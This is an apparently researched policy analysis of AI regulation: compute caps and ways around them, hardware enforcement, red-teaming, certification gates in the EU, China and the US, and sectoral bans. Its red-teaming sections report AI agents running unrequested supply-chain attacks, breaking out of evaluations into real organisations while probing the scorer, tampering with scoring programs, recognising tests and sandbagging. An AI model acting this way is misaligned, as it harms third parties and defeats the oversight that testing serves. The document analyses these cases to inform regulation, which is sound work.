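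| Gain per year | Source | What the estimate measures | Time until 10²⁵ does the work of today's 10²⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | Ho and colleagues | Computing for initial training to reach a given accuracy at predicting text | 2.1 years |
| 6-fold | Epoch AI | Training compute to reach a given level across many benchmarks | 1.3 years |
| 16-fold | Scher, low figure | Least training compute of any model to reach a given benchmark score | 0.8 years |
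| 60-fold | Scher, high figure | The same | 0.6 years |

Scher's figures are higher partly because they describe developers catching up with stronger models. They include refinement after the initial training, and the developer of a cheap model can copy proven methods or train on a stronger model's answers. If one country capped its own companies while others continued, the capped companies could catch up in the same way, and the higher figures would be relevant. Under a worldwide cap, there would be no new, larger models to copy, so the lower figures seem a better guide.

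The cap might also change the rate. Some methods show their value only in large runs, and researchers could no longer try them. But scarcity can encourage efficiency. Bornstein and Bedi argue that American limits on chip exports pushed China's DeepSeek to develop methods that needed less computing. All four figures come from a period without a cap, so they could be too high or too low under one.

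The table also gives a rough estimate of how much longer patients would wait under a cap. If a version of Hygeia needed 10²⁶ operations today, a fixed cap of 10²⁵ would delay it by about two years at the lowest rate and seven months at the highest. Its dangerous knowledge of biology would be delayed by the same amount. A fixed cap therefore only delays the danger, and its value depends on whether people use that time to improve defences.

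To keep capability constant, a government would have to lower the cap regularly. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) suggests a panel of experts that adjusts the limit when a model reaches a known level of performance with less computing than before. If efficiency tripled in a year, a cap of 10²⁵ operations would fall to about 3.3 × 10²⁴. If it rose 60-fold, the cap would fall to about 1.7 × 10²³, which a hundred chips running at 10¹⁵ operations a second could complete in under three weeks. The regulator would then be policing universities and small start-ups as well as a few large companies.

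### Inference and distillation

A company can also get more from a capped model by running it longer. Suppose a small Hygeia has a 5% chance of designing a working drug candidate on each attempt. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 100 succeeds is over 99%. This helps only if someone can identify the successful attempt, which is easier for a program that either runs or crashes than for a drug that needs a trial.

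*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) suggests that a capability needing 10²⁶ training operations in a model that answers once might need only 10²⁴ in one that reasons for longer or makes many attempts. These figures are illustrative rather than measured, but a hundredfold reduction in training compute would undermine a cap about as much as four years of efficiency tripling every year. Ansari finds that neither the EU threshold nor the former American one attached any duty to inference.

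Companies already have the computing power for this. Bornstein and Bedi estimate that answering ChatGPT's users takes around 10²⁷ operations a year, about as many as the largest training runs take.

*Keep the Future Human* would also limit an AI system to 10²⁰ operations a second. This limit is generous. A dense model with 500 billion parameters needs about 10¹² operations to produce a token, so the limit would allow 100 million tokens a second, enough for a million copies of the model each writing 100 tokens a second. The limit might prevent the most extreme uses of computing, but it would permit a much larger swarm than the one that caused OpenAI's trouble in July 2026.

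Developers can also get around a cap through distillation, which means training a small model on a larger model's answers so that it acquires much of the larger model's ability. The European Commission counts the compute used to generate answers that aren't public towards the small model's total, but not the compute used to train the larger model. The small model's total could therefore stay below 10²⁵ operations even if the larger model was trained with 10²⁶.

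Counting the parent model's full training compute toward the distilled model's total would close this gap, but then even a tiny model for hospital receptionists would count as a frontier model if it were distilled from one. It would be better to investigate any model that performs unusually well for its reported compute, as Erben and colleagues suggest. The cause might be a powerful parent, an undeclared training run or a new method, and a regulator would want to know about all of them.

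### Enforcing a cap through hardware

The EU, the UK and the United States have all relied on developers to report their computing figures honestly, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026). The paper rates 20 ways to monitor, verify or enforce limits through hardware. The most practical ones use information that cloud providers already collect, such as billing records and chip-hours. In one set of tests, software recognised AI training with 95% accuracy, but nobody was trying to fool it. Billing records also don't cover companies that own their chips, including several frontier developers.

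A stronger approach builds the limit into the chip. A meter would count operations, and the chip would stop when its licence ran out. In one design, 10,000 small security blocks spread across the chip would check the licence independently. They would take up less than 1% of an H100, but a determined owner could attack them individually. Another design puts a single guard processor in a sealed case around the chip, which is easier to protect but creates a single point of failure. H100s already have counters that track operations, but these are meant for finding faults, and Ansari considers them the weakest option against an owner who wants to cheat.

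Chips could also carry a fixed list of the other chips they may connect to. This would limit the size of a cluster without requiring anyone to see what it was doing.

None of the on-chip meters is ready. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development and about four more years before enough chips have them, so a government that began now would wait about five and a half to eight years. If efficiency triples each year, a model trained under a fixed cap could by then match one that would need at least 400 times as much computing today. A government that wants a cap soon would have to rely on auditors, cloud records and whistleblowers, with penalties severe enough to deter false reports.

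Even with good meters, people could still tamper with chips. Ansari argues for the standard that nuclear inspectors use, which is that tampering should leave evidence. That is a reasonable goal for inspected data centres, but it would do little about chips that inspectors never find.

### What red-teaming adds

Regulators base thresholds on computing power because they can know it early. Belfield points out that people often learn what a model can do only after training, or even after release. Erben and colleagues estimate that one to three weeks before the main training begins, a developer knows whether the run will pass the threshold, but red-teamers have nothing to test yet.

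Once the model exists, red-teamers can test for dangerous abilities that a count of operations wouldn't reveal. Two versions of Hygeia could be trained with the same 9 × 10²⁴ operations, one mostly on medical scans and the other mostly on virology papers. A cap would treat them identically, but red-teamers would soon discover which one could help someone make a pathogen.

Red-teamers can examine what a model is able to do, whether users can get around its safeguards, and what it does without being asked. In September 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models by agreement with developers, published results on what GPT-6 Astra does without being asked. Testers switched off OpenAI's cyber filters and ran a pre-release version in a fully simulated environment. In 29.2% of runs, Astra completed a supply-chain attack, which reaches victims through software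 they trust. Nobody had requested the attack, and the targets were outside Astra's assignment. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did this in 6.3% of runs, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026).

The test measured the model without its filters rather than the product that customers receive. This is the right test for a rule about training or internal use, because employees or thieves might run the model without filters. A rule about public release also needs tests with every safeguard in place.

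In OpenAI's own test of Astra's safeguards, the model refused 91.5% of forbidden cyber requests. If each attempt independently had an 8.5% chance of getting past the refusals, someone who tried ten times would have about a 59% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts aren't independent, and OpenAI has other filters, but a regulator should ask how much effort a successful attack takes as well as how often single attempts fail.

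A government could use these results to set the cap. If red-teamers found that a model trained with 8 × 10²⁴ operations gave substantial help with a biological weapon, a cap of 10²⁵ would be too high. The government should be slower to raise the cap after a clean result than to lower it after a bad one, because the testers might not have asked the right questions. Certification rules would determine whether a model that fails may be released.

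### Tests that mislead

The most serious problem for this regime is that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, as Bengio and colleagues found. A model that behaves well only when it recognises a test could pass every test and then act differently in a hospital. More tests of the same kind would not help, but testers could copy real working conditions more closely or look for signs in the model's reasoning that it suspects a test.

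Companies could also train their models to do badly on tests on purpose (sandbagging) if a high score would bring tighter limits. The AI Futures Project thinks auditors could often detect this by briefly training the model on the tested tasks. If its score then jumped far more than that should allow, the model probably had the ability already. Automated auditors could also search the company's research records for signs of sandbagging.

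Scores also depend on how testers count cheating. Suppose an agent gets 100 hacking tasks, solves 50 without cheating, passes another 20 by tampering with the scoring program and fails 30. Its score is 50% if the tampered tasks count as failures, 70% if they count as successes, and 62.5% if the testers discard them. A law that restricted models scoring above 60% would therefore apply to this agent under the last two counting rules but not the first. Regulators should choose the counting rule in advance and publish the number of tampered tasks separately, because breaking into the scoring program may be the most worrying result in a test of hacking.

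### Tests that reached real systems

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cyber evaluation attacked outside systems and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. METR concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked.

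Anthropic had this problem too. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that Anthropic's models entered the systems of three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations. The incidents went back to April, but Anthropic disclosed them at the end of July.

These incidents complicate any law that requires red-teaming, because such a law would lead to many more tests of dangerous abilities, some by people with less experience than OpenAI or Anthropic. The law would have to regulate the tests as well as the models. It could require testers to evaluate hacking skills on networks with no internet connection, while someone outside the test team monitors the traffic and has the authority to stop the run. It could also require developers to report every escape to the regulator within a day or so, since Anthropic's took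 months to become public.

Stricter isolation makes testing less realistic, because a sealed network has invented companies and no live websites. A capable model may detect the difference, and its good behaviour would then be weaker evidence of how it would act outside the test. Testers could reduce this problem by building detailed copies of real networks, but those are expensive, and a small developer might need to use a shared facility run by a government institute.

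## Certification-only deployment

Red-team results protect the public only if somebody can act on them. Under certification-only deployment, a company may release an AI system only after a public authority or an accredited body has approved it. If officials do nothing, the company must keep Hygeia on its own servers, whereas it could sell Hygeia if officials only had the power to block dangerous models.

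### From application to release

Hygeia's developer would probably first submit a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use, with evidence for each step. To show that Hygeia won't help an amateur make a pathogen, the company could argue that the model lacks the knowledge or that its safeguards block the requests. The first argument is stronger because it still holds if someone steals the weights. But that argument is hard to make for a model that is very good at biology, so the company would have to rely mostly on its safeguards and explain how it will monitor users after release.

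Somebody then has to check the evidence. The company's own staff know Hygeia best, but they want it to pass. A private assessor is more independent, though it may depend on fees from the companies it assesses. A government laboratory avoids that conflict and can use classified knowledge about weapons, but it has to compete with the companies for staff.

The authority also needs a standard of proof. It could require the company to show that it took reasonable care, that the benefits outweigh the risks, or that the chance of serious harm is below a set number. The numerical standard requires a lot of testing. If testers run *n* independent trials without a failure, they can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*. To show that Hygeia gives dangerous help in fewer than one in a million attempts, they would need about three million attempts without a failure. Those attempts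 would also have to resemble the behaviour of real attackers, who search for the rare request that works. For misuse, the authority would therefore have to judge whether the benefits outweigh the risks.

If the authority approved Hygeia, it could attach conditions, such as limiting use to hospitals and requiring the company to report serious incidents within three days. If users later extracted pathogen recipes, the authority could suspend the certificate and order the company to return to an earlier version. Hospitals would need notice and a substitute, neither of which Anthropic's customers had when they lost access to Fable 5 because of the Commerce Department's order.

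### Gates in Europe, China and the United States

In the EU's conformity assessment, the company behind a high-risk AI system documents it, manages its risks, checks the training data, arranges human oversight, and tests accuracy and security. For most of the high-risk uses that the AI Act lists, such as hiring and credit scoring, the company then judges its own compliance, signs a declaration, and adds the CE mark without outside approval.

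Some biometric systems and many products that already need an outside check, such as medical devices, must go to a notified body, an organisation authorised by a national government to assess products. So if Hygeia diagnosed cancer, it would need a notified body's certificate, but a version that sorted job applications would need only the company's signature.

Most of this is not yet in force. The July 2026 amendments, known as the Digital Omnibus, postponed the duties for the listed high-risk uses from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. One reason was that the technical standards weren't ready, so companies would have had to prove compliance without an agreed way to measure it.

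Since August 2023, China has required companies to carry out a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration of China before offering the public a generative AI service able to influence public opinion. In practice, this covers most public chatbots. A provincial office reviews each filing before the national regulator does. The regulator had counted 302 completed filings by the end of 2024 and 748 by the end of 2025. By then, another 435 applications had gone through a simpler local registration, mostly because they were built on a model that someone else had filed.

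A Chinese technical standard from 2024 sets unusually precise pass marks. The company writes at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 kinds of risk and draws 1,000 at random. At least 90% of the model's answers to these must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions it should refuse, and no more than 5% of a sample it should answer.

These numbers show that a government can review hundreds of models a year before release. But the first risks on the standard's list are political, such as inciting people to subvert state power, and a chatbot with extensive knowledge of pathogens could still pass. The filing rules also don't cover models that a company uses only internally. A government with the power to approve AI models can decide what they may tell people, and it can use that power for censorship as easily as for safety.

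In the United States, the FDA reviews AI that diagnoses or treats patients as a medical device. Its public list had more than 1,200 AI-enabled devices by mid-2025. Most reached the market because the maker showed that the device was "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale. The riskiest devices need premarket approval, which requires reasonable assurance that the device is safe and effective.

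Medical review works fairly well because each device has an intended use. If a program detects bleeding in the brain, reviewers can compare its answers with those of specialists on a few hundred scans. Hygeia could also write software, advise on drug doses and plan experiments, and no existing device is equivalent to it. The FDA could approve Hygeia for reading scans, but that approval would provide little information about the model as a whole.

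### Approving a model that keeps changing

Developers update AI models often, but an approval covers only the version the authority examined. If every change needed a new application, companies might leave known faults in place to avoid the wait. But without any review of changes, a company could get a cautious version approved and then replace it with a less cautious one.

American device law has a useful compromise. Since December 2022, the FDA has been able to approve a predetermined change control plan along with a device. The plan describes the changes the maker intends, how it will develop and test them, and their risks. Suppose the FDA has approved a plan to retrain Hygeia's lung-scan function on images from new scanners, provided that it still finds at least 94% of the tumours in an agreed test set. If a retrained version passes this test, the company can release it that day; otherwise,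 the old version stays in use. Adding skin cancer detection would be outside the plan and would need a new application.

Each version has to be compared with a fixed standard. If the plan required only that each version be no more than one percentage point worse than the last, ten updates could take Hygeia from 95% to 85% without breaking the rule.

The AI Act has a similar provision for high-risk systems. A company needs a new assessment after a substantial modification, but not for changes that it specified in advance and included in the first assessment.

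Such a plan is harder to write for a general-purpose model, because training that improves one ability can change others. Teaching Hygeia to write better code, for example, may also make it better at hacking. The plan would therefore have to require the full set of tests for dangerous abilities after each significant update and limit how far any score may rise. Customers might also make important changes without altering the weights, such as connecting Hygeia to laboratory robots or running a thousand copies together, so a certificate should specify the tools and scale of use that the authority considered.

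### Two ways for a gate to fail

Any certification process can approve a harmful system or refuse a beneficial one. Stricter requirements make the first error less likely but usually make the second more likely.

Suppose 100 models apply for approval in a year, and 10 of them would cause serious harm. A lenient approval process might block 8 of the 10 harmful models and 9 of the 90 beneficial ones, while a strict process might block 9 harmful models and 36 beneficial ones.

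| | Harmful models approved | Beneficial models refused |
|---|---|---|
| Lenient gate | 2 | 9 |
| Strict gate | 1 | 36 |

The strict gate stops one more harmful model than the lenient gate but refuses 27 more beneficial ones. It is better if one bad approval does more than 27 times as much harm as one wrongful refusal. If a harmful model would kill 1,000 people and each wrongful refusal leads to 20 deaths before the company can reapply, the strict gate prevents 1,000 deaths and leads to 540. If each refusal leads to 50 deaths, the total rises to 1,350, and the lenient gate is better.

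The answer also depends on how common harmful models are. If only one in 100 were harmful and both gates had the same error rates as before, the harm from a bad approval would have to be about 300 times the loss from a refusal to justify certification. That might be true of a model that could help start a pandemic, but it is unlikely for software that sorts job applications. This is a good argument for limiting certification to systems that could cause a catastrophe.

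Regulators have a reason to be too strict. If they approve Hygeia and it causes deaths, the victims can be identified and Congress holds hearings, but if they refuse it, nobody can identify the patients it would have saved. Only a better test can reduce wrongful approvals and wrongful refusals at the same time. China's limits on refusing harmless questions are a rare example of a regulator trying to measure both kinds of error.

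### Boeing and dependence on the applicant

An applicant can push a regulator the other way. Regulatory capture happens when a regulator comes to serve the industry it should be regulating. This can happen without bribery if the regulator relies on the industry for knowledge and staff.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets employees of American aircraft makers do much of the certification work on its behalf. When Boeing developed the 737 MAX, about 45 FAA staff oversaw a Boeing unit of about 1,500 people. The aircraft had new software, MCAS, that could push the nose down in response to a single sensor. During development, Boeing made the software about four times as powerful, but the FAA officials deciding what training pilots needed did not learn of the change in time. Boeing later admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS.

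The FAA certified the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2017. In October 2018, a faulty sensor reading led MCAS, the plane's automated flight-control software, to push a Lion Air flight into a dive, and everyone aboard died. The FAA then estimated that the fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if nobody fixed the problem, but it let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. An Ethiopian Airlines flight crashed less than five months later, bringing the death toll from the two accidents to 346. The United States grounded the MAX only after this second crash, and after China and the EU had done so. It stayed grounded for 20 months.

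The FAA failed to track a change made during certification, and then hesitated to withdraw its approval. Both problems could easily recur with AI. A frontier developer may alter a model's training until days before release, and an authority that has approved a model used by millions of people will be reluctant to admit a mistake. An AI regulator could also depend on applicants even more than the FAA did, because a handful of companies employ most of the people who understand frontier models.

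Delegation is still reasonably defensible. Airliners became very safe under a system that used it for decades, and a regulator that repeated all of Boeing's engineering would need thousands more engineers. In the safer version, the company produces the evidence, the regulator chooses the evaluator, and a levy on the whole industry pays the fees. The regulator's staff should also see the test logs and every late change.

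Anthropic's draft bill, which it has circulated in Congress, would do less to protect independence. It would let AI companies pay their evaluators if the payment did not depend on the results, as The News' *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* explains. An evaluator that wants next year's contract could still hesitate to report bad results. Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, objects more generally to AI companies helping to write their own rules. "No to them writing the regulations," he said at a hearing in September, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*.

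### What Congress might require

Hawley and Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, proposed a federal testing programme in September 2025. Their bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (S. 2938), covers systems trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The Energy Department would have 90 days to set up a programme of classified tests, including red-teaming. Developers would have to take part and hand over their weights, code and training data on request. Anyone who released a covered system without complying would face a fine of at least $1 million a day.

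S. 2938 sets no pass mark, so a company that took part could do badly on every test and still release the model the next day. The bill is best understood as a way to gather evidence for a certification law. The energy secretary would recommend standards, certification procedures and licensing requirements to Congress within 360 days, and the programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

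Congress would have to rewrite some of the bill's definitions before using them as a pass mark. A "loss-of-control scenario" includes any case in which a system "behaves contrary to its instruction". Read literally, that covers a chatbot that writes 300 words when asked for 200, so every model would fail. The threshold could also become outdated, because the secretary could change the definition of a covered system only if Congress passed a joint resolution approving the change. The minimum fine of $1 million is small for the largest companies. A developer with revenue of $20 billion a year takes in that much in about 26 minutes, although a court could impose a larger fine. *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) describes a House discussion draft in which $1 million a day is the maximum.

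Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* lists no action on S. 2938 after its referral to the Senate Commerce Committee on the day Hawley introduced it. The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, unless both chambers pass it first. Its ideas may outlast it, since a 2026 draft from Senator Blackburn's office has a section on AI risk with nearly the same headings. Hawley has turned towards making companies liable for what their agents do.

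Majority leader John Thune, Commerce Committee chair Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar have been negotiating the second Senate proposal. According to Reuters' *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*, it would let the government block the release of certain unsafe models, and companies could challenge the decision in federal court. Developers would have a "duty of care" to design products with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks. States could no longer enforce their own laws on some of the same risks.

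Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) adds that the commerce secretary could demand proof of reasonable precautions and send government auditors to test products. It was not clear what would count as reasonable. If a company could release a model while its court case continued, it could sue to get around the block, but if it had to wait for a ruling, a mistaken official could keep a useful model off the market for months.

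By mid-September, negotiators had published no text and were still arguing about who should run the tests (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Two weeks later the talks were at a standstill, and Cruz said the committee could not consider the bill until after the election (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). By late November he was hoping for agreement on catastrophic risk in the next Congress, according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly*. On 4 December, the Associated Press found no consensus on which core ideas might become law or on whether federal rules should override state rules.

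Several other proposals are also in circulation:

| Proposal | If officials do nothing | What would stop a release | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| S. 2938 | Release after taking part in tests | Refusing to take part | In committee, with no recorded progress |
| Senate draft | Release, subject to the duty of care | A government block, open to challenge in court | Under negotiation |
| FRONTIER Act | Release, subject to audits and reporting | An emergency order from the commerce secretary | In the House, with 11 co-sponsors |
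| Anthropic's draft | Release, after testing and reporting | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | Private draft |
| Sanders–Casar bill | No release of covered models | Lack of approval | In committee |
| Jayapal's charter plan | No release of high-risk systems | Lack of approval | Not yet a bill |

Only the last two are certification in the full sense. Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* explains that, after the Sanders–Casar pause, a new department would authorise development and approve qualifying models before deployment. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) describes a plan to license companies as well as systems. Congress would have to approve any AI company worth $1 billion or more, and companies would need reapproval every ten years. Executives would certify compliance every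 quarter under penalty of perjury, which might have helped at Boeing. But asking Congress to approve individual companies would invite the lobbying that leads to capture.

The FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in the summer, would let a new Commerce Department official license independent assessors, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). The commerce secretary could suspend a model only after finding an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).

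Anthropic's threshold is higher still. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), there must be a foreseeable, near-term risk that a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control will cause more than $1 billion in damage, or kill or seriously injure more than 50 people. Under certification the company would have to show that Hygeia was safe enough, but under this draft the government would have to convince a judge that a catastrophe was near, and the evidence for that may not exist until it is too late to act.

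Proposals that would let companies release models by default have more Republican support, so they are more likely to pass. But Trump may block even these, since he has suggested that he wouldn't sign new rules for AI.

### Objections to certification

Critics say that an authority cannot certify general-purpose models because nobody has agreed on a test. The EU's delay over standards and models' ability to recognise when they are being tested lend this objection some support. Supporters can reply that not knowing a model's dangers is a poor reason to release it. But if an authority refused every model whose safety it could not prove, certification would become a moratorium. The authority could instead begin with a few grave dangers for which tests already exist, such as help with pathogens or cyberattacks, and approve other models for limited use while evidence accumulates, although this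 approach would still miss dangers that nobody had thought to test for.

Requiring certification only at release also does nothing about harm before then, such as the attack by OpenAI's agents during an evaluation. S. 2938 would let the energy secretary request a model's weights once a developer began training it, but the ban applies only to release outside the developer's custody. Lawmakers could require approval before internal use, and the FRONTIER Act's emergency orders would cover that stage. But a developer produces many versions during training and may use each one briefly, so approval would be practical only at a few points, such as before a model gets internet access or starts to do AI research without close supervision.

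Certification can also protect large companies from competition. A $20 million application would cost 0.1% of annual revenue for a company earning $20 billion, but 40% for one earning $50 million. The objection is weak for frontier developers, because anyone who can spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a model can afford the application. According to Baker Botts, Anthropic's framework would cover only developers of very large models whose annual AI revenue exceeds $500 million or whose annual AI research budget exceeds $1 billion. However, a revenue threshold could miss a small company that makes a dangerous model by distilling a larger one.

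The objection is stronger for the many firms that adapt someone else's model. If start-ups had to recertify all of Hygeia to sell a version for vets, few would try. China's simpler registration for applications built on filed models is a sensible answer, provided that the start-up doesn't weaken the original safeguards.

Open weights are the hardest case, because withdrawing a model's certificate does not remove the copies people have already downloaded. S. 2938 rightly counts publishing a model's weights as deployment, but a published model needs a stricter test than a hosted one. Testers should assume that users will remove the safeguards and train the model further, so the company would have to show that Hygeia lacks dangerous knowledge. An authority could also require a year of hosted use before publication, which would reveal some problems while the company could still switch the model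 off. Researchers and small firms that depend on open models would have to wait longer for them.

No national authority can apply that test to weights a foreign company publishes abroad. American officials could stop hospitals and cloud companies from using an uncertified Chinese model, but they could do little about someone who downloads it and runs it at home. If comparable open models are available from abroad, refusing to certify a domestic one protects people much less but harms its developer just as much. A certification rule for open weights would therefore work far better if the United States and China both adopted it.

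## Sectoral bans

Sectoral bans forbid particular uses of AI. A government can impose them even if it cannot tell whether a general-purpose model is safe overall. Under one such ban, for example, Hygeia's developer could train the model and sell it to hospitals, but nobody could offer it as a therapist. According to Global Network Initiative's *“Hard” Governance in AI Deployment*, governments have so far required companies to use AI, for instance to find illegal posts, more often than they have restricted where companies may use it.

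### How a ban on a use works

A ban needs a definition of the forbidden use, exceptions, an enforcer and a penalty. California's SB 947, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 30 September 2026, has all four. From July 2027, employers may not rely solely on an automated decision system to discipline or dismiss an employee. The law defines such a system as software whose simplified output, such as a score, assists or replaces human judgement and materially affects people (text reproduced in GovBuddy, *SB 947*, 2026).

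Suppose a delivery company's software scores couriers on customer ratings and lateness, then closes the account of anyone who scores below 60. Earlier drafts covered any "worker" and included "deactivation" decisions, so a courier would have had a right to a written notice and a year of their own data. The successive digests in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026) show that legislators changed "worker" to "employee" and dropped "deactivation". If the couriers are independent contractors, as app-based drivers in California usually are, the final law doesn't protect them. The same software would come back under the law if the company hired the couriers as employees. (The word "deactivation" survives in one clause about the burden of proof, probably by accident.)

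Newsom had vetoed a broader bill in 2025, objecting that it imposed notice requirements on businesses using "even the most innocuous tools" (Elletson, *Calif. Gov. Vetoes Regulation Of AI In Employment Decisions*, 2025). That bill also covered hiring, promotion and contractors, according to National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace* (2026). Legislators probably had to narrow the definition to get a law signed.

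An employer that relies "primarily" on the software must have a person corroborate the decision, though the law doesn't define "primarily". The reviewer may use the same data as the software, so a wrong delivery time in the company's records could skew both assessments. The law exempts some defence and aviation work, as well as union agreements that explicitly waive it and protect workers in other ways.

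The state labor commissioner and public prosecutors enforce the law, and the civil penalty is $500 per violation. If they caught one unlawful dismissal in ten, the expected penalty would be $50, less than an hour of many managers' time costs. Courts can add punitive damages and legal costs, but legislators removed an earlier provision that let workers sue for damages themselves.

### Article 5 of the EU AI Act

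Article 5 of the AI Act contains the EU's main list of forbidden AI uses. Its first eight bans have applied since 2 February 2025, and most are narrower than their names suggest.

| Forbidden practice | Main limit or exception |
|---|---|
| Manipulation or deception | It must distort behaviour and cause, or be likely to cause, significant harm |
| Exploiting age, disability or poverty | The same |
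| Social scoring | The resulting treatment must be disproportionate, or unrelated to the setting the data came from |
| Predicting that a person will commit a crime | Only predictions based solely on profiling or personality |
| Collecting facial images for recognition databases | Only untargeted collection from the internet or CCTV |
| Recognising emotions at work or in education | Medical and safety uses remain legal |
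| Inferring race, religion, sexual orientation and similar traits from biometric data | Some labelling and filtering of lawfully acquired data remains legal |
| Live biometric identification by police in public places | Three exceptions |

Small differences in wording matter here too. The Act doesn't count tiredness as an emotion, so a haulage firm may use a camera that detects sleepy drivers. If the supplier adds a feature that detects angry drivers, the firm needs a genuine safety reason to use it.

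The ban on live identification applies only to police use. WilmerHale's *Prohibited AI Practices* (2024) notes that companies may still sell the systems. Police may use them to search for missing people and victims of certain serious crimes, to prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, and to find suspects in listed offences that carry a maximum sentence of at least four years. National law must allow the use, and a judge or independent authority must normally approve it first. In an emergency, police can start immediately but must request approval within 24 hours.

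These conditions protect bystanders as well as suspects. If police scan 100,000 faces at a railway station and the software wrongly matches one in 1,000, it will flag about 100 innocent people. But the ban doesn't cover searches of recorded footage, which the Act regulates through its approval process for high-risk systems. Police who wait until the next day can run much the same search under weaker rules.

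Compliance Kit's *Prohibited AI Practice (Article 5 EU AI Act)* puts the maximum fine for a company that breaks Article 5 at €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover. For large companies the higher amount applies, so one with a turnover of €20 billion risks a fine of up to €1.4 billion. Police forces may risk much less, because each member state decides how far to fine its own public bodies. The Act's most heavily debated ban, which applies to police, could therefore have the weakest penalty.

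### Intimate images and child sexual abuse material

In late 2025 people used Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, to undress women in photographs without their consent. The scandal led EU legislators to add two bans to Article 5 of the AI Act. One covers realistic intimate images, video or audio of identifiable people who haven't consented, and the other covers child sexual abuse material. Both bans apply from 2 December 2026.

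The Next Web's *Brussels strikes deal to thin out AI Act and outlaw nudification apps* (2026) described the political agreement as a ban on tools whose "primary purpose" was to make such images. That test would have missed Grok, which has many other purposes. The final text, in the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), is broader. It forbids companies to offer systems intended to produce the material. It also covers any system that foreseeably and repeatably produces it without significant technical modification, unless the system has reasonable and adequate safeguards. The legality of an image generator can therefore depend on whether its filters work.

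Users break the rule only if they intend to make the forbidden material. The ban on intimate images doesn't cover cartoons or the brightening of an existing photograph, and doctors may in some cases create medical images of a patient who is unable to consent. The police can generate abuse material for an investigation where national law allows it. Red-teamers have a similar exception because testing a filter requires trying to get past it.

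The hardest cases will involve open weights. If a company publishes the weights of an image model with good filters, and a hobbyist can remove the filters in an afternoon, a regulator would have to decide whether such quick work counts as a "significant technical modification". If it doesn't, the company may be liable for what the hobbyist makes possible, and might stop publishing image models.

The European Commission's AI Office will enforce the bans when a company builds a system on its own model, with some exceptions, and when a system is part of one of the largest online platforms. National authorities supervise most other systems. The AI Office can enter business premises, demand access to a system, and impose daily penalties of up to 5% of a company's average daily turnover until it complies.

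### Therapy in Illinois and face recognition in San Francisco

Illinois banned AI therapy in August 2025. Its *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act* allows only licensed professionals to offer therapy to the public. They may use AI for scheduling, billing and notes, but may not let it hold therapeutic conversations with clients, make independent decisions or detect emotions. AI may draft a treatment plan if the therapist reviews and approves it.

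The state's professional regulator can impose fines of up to $10,000 per violation, but the Act doesn't define how to count violations. For an app with 5,000 users in Illinois, the maximum is $10,000 if offering the app counts as one violation, or $50 million if each user counts as a separate violation.

The Act exempts self-help materials that do not "purport to offer therapy". A company might therefore rename its AI therapist a "wellness companion" and keep the same model and much the same conversations. To stop this, the regulator would have to examine what the product does as well as what it is called. General chatbots are even harder to cover, because millions of people discuss their problems with products that were never marketed as therapy.

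The exemption also favors the wrong companies. A developer that runs clinical trials and wants to advertise the results falls under the ban, while one that makes no medical claims may escape it. In a trial that Dartmouth researchers published in March 2025, people with depression who used a chatbot called Therabot reported an average 51% fall in symptoms. The comparison group was on a waiting list and staff monitored the chatbot's messages, so the result is weak evidence about unsupervised apps, but it suggests that a complete ban will deprive some patients of a useful treatment.

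In May 2019, San Francisco banned city departments, including the police, from obtaining, keeping, accessing or using face recognition or any information that comes from it. The first version covered even staff phones that unlock by recognising a face, and the city had to amend it within months. The ban has never covered private shops or federal officers at the airport.

The city's police found a different gap. In May 2024 *The Washington Post* reported that officers had asked outside agencies at least five times to run face searches for them, although the police said none produced a match. A department doesn't violate the ordinance by receiving a result it didn't request, but these officers had requested the searches. A city has much less control over searches that outside agencies run for its officers than over its own purchases.

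### Human control of nuclear weapons

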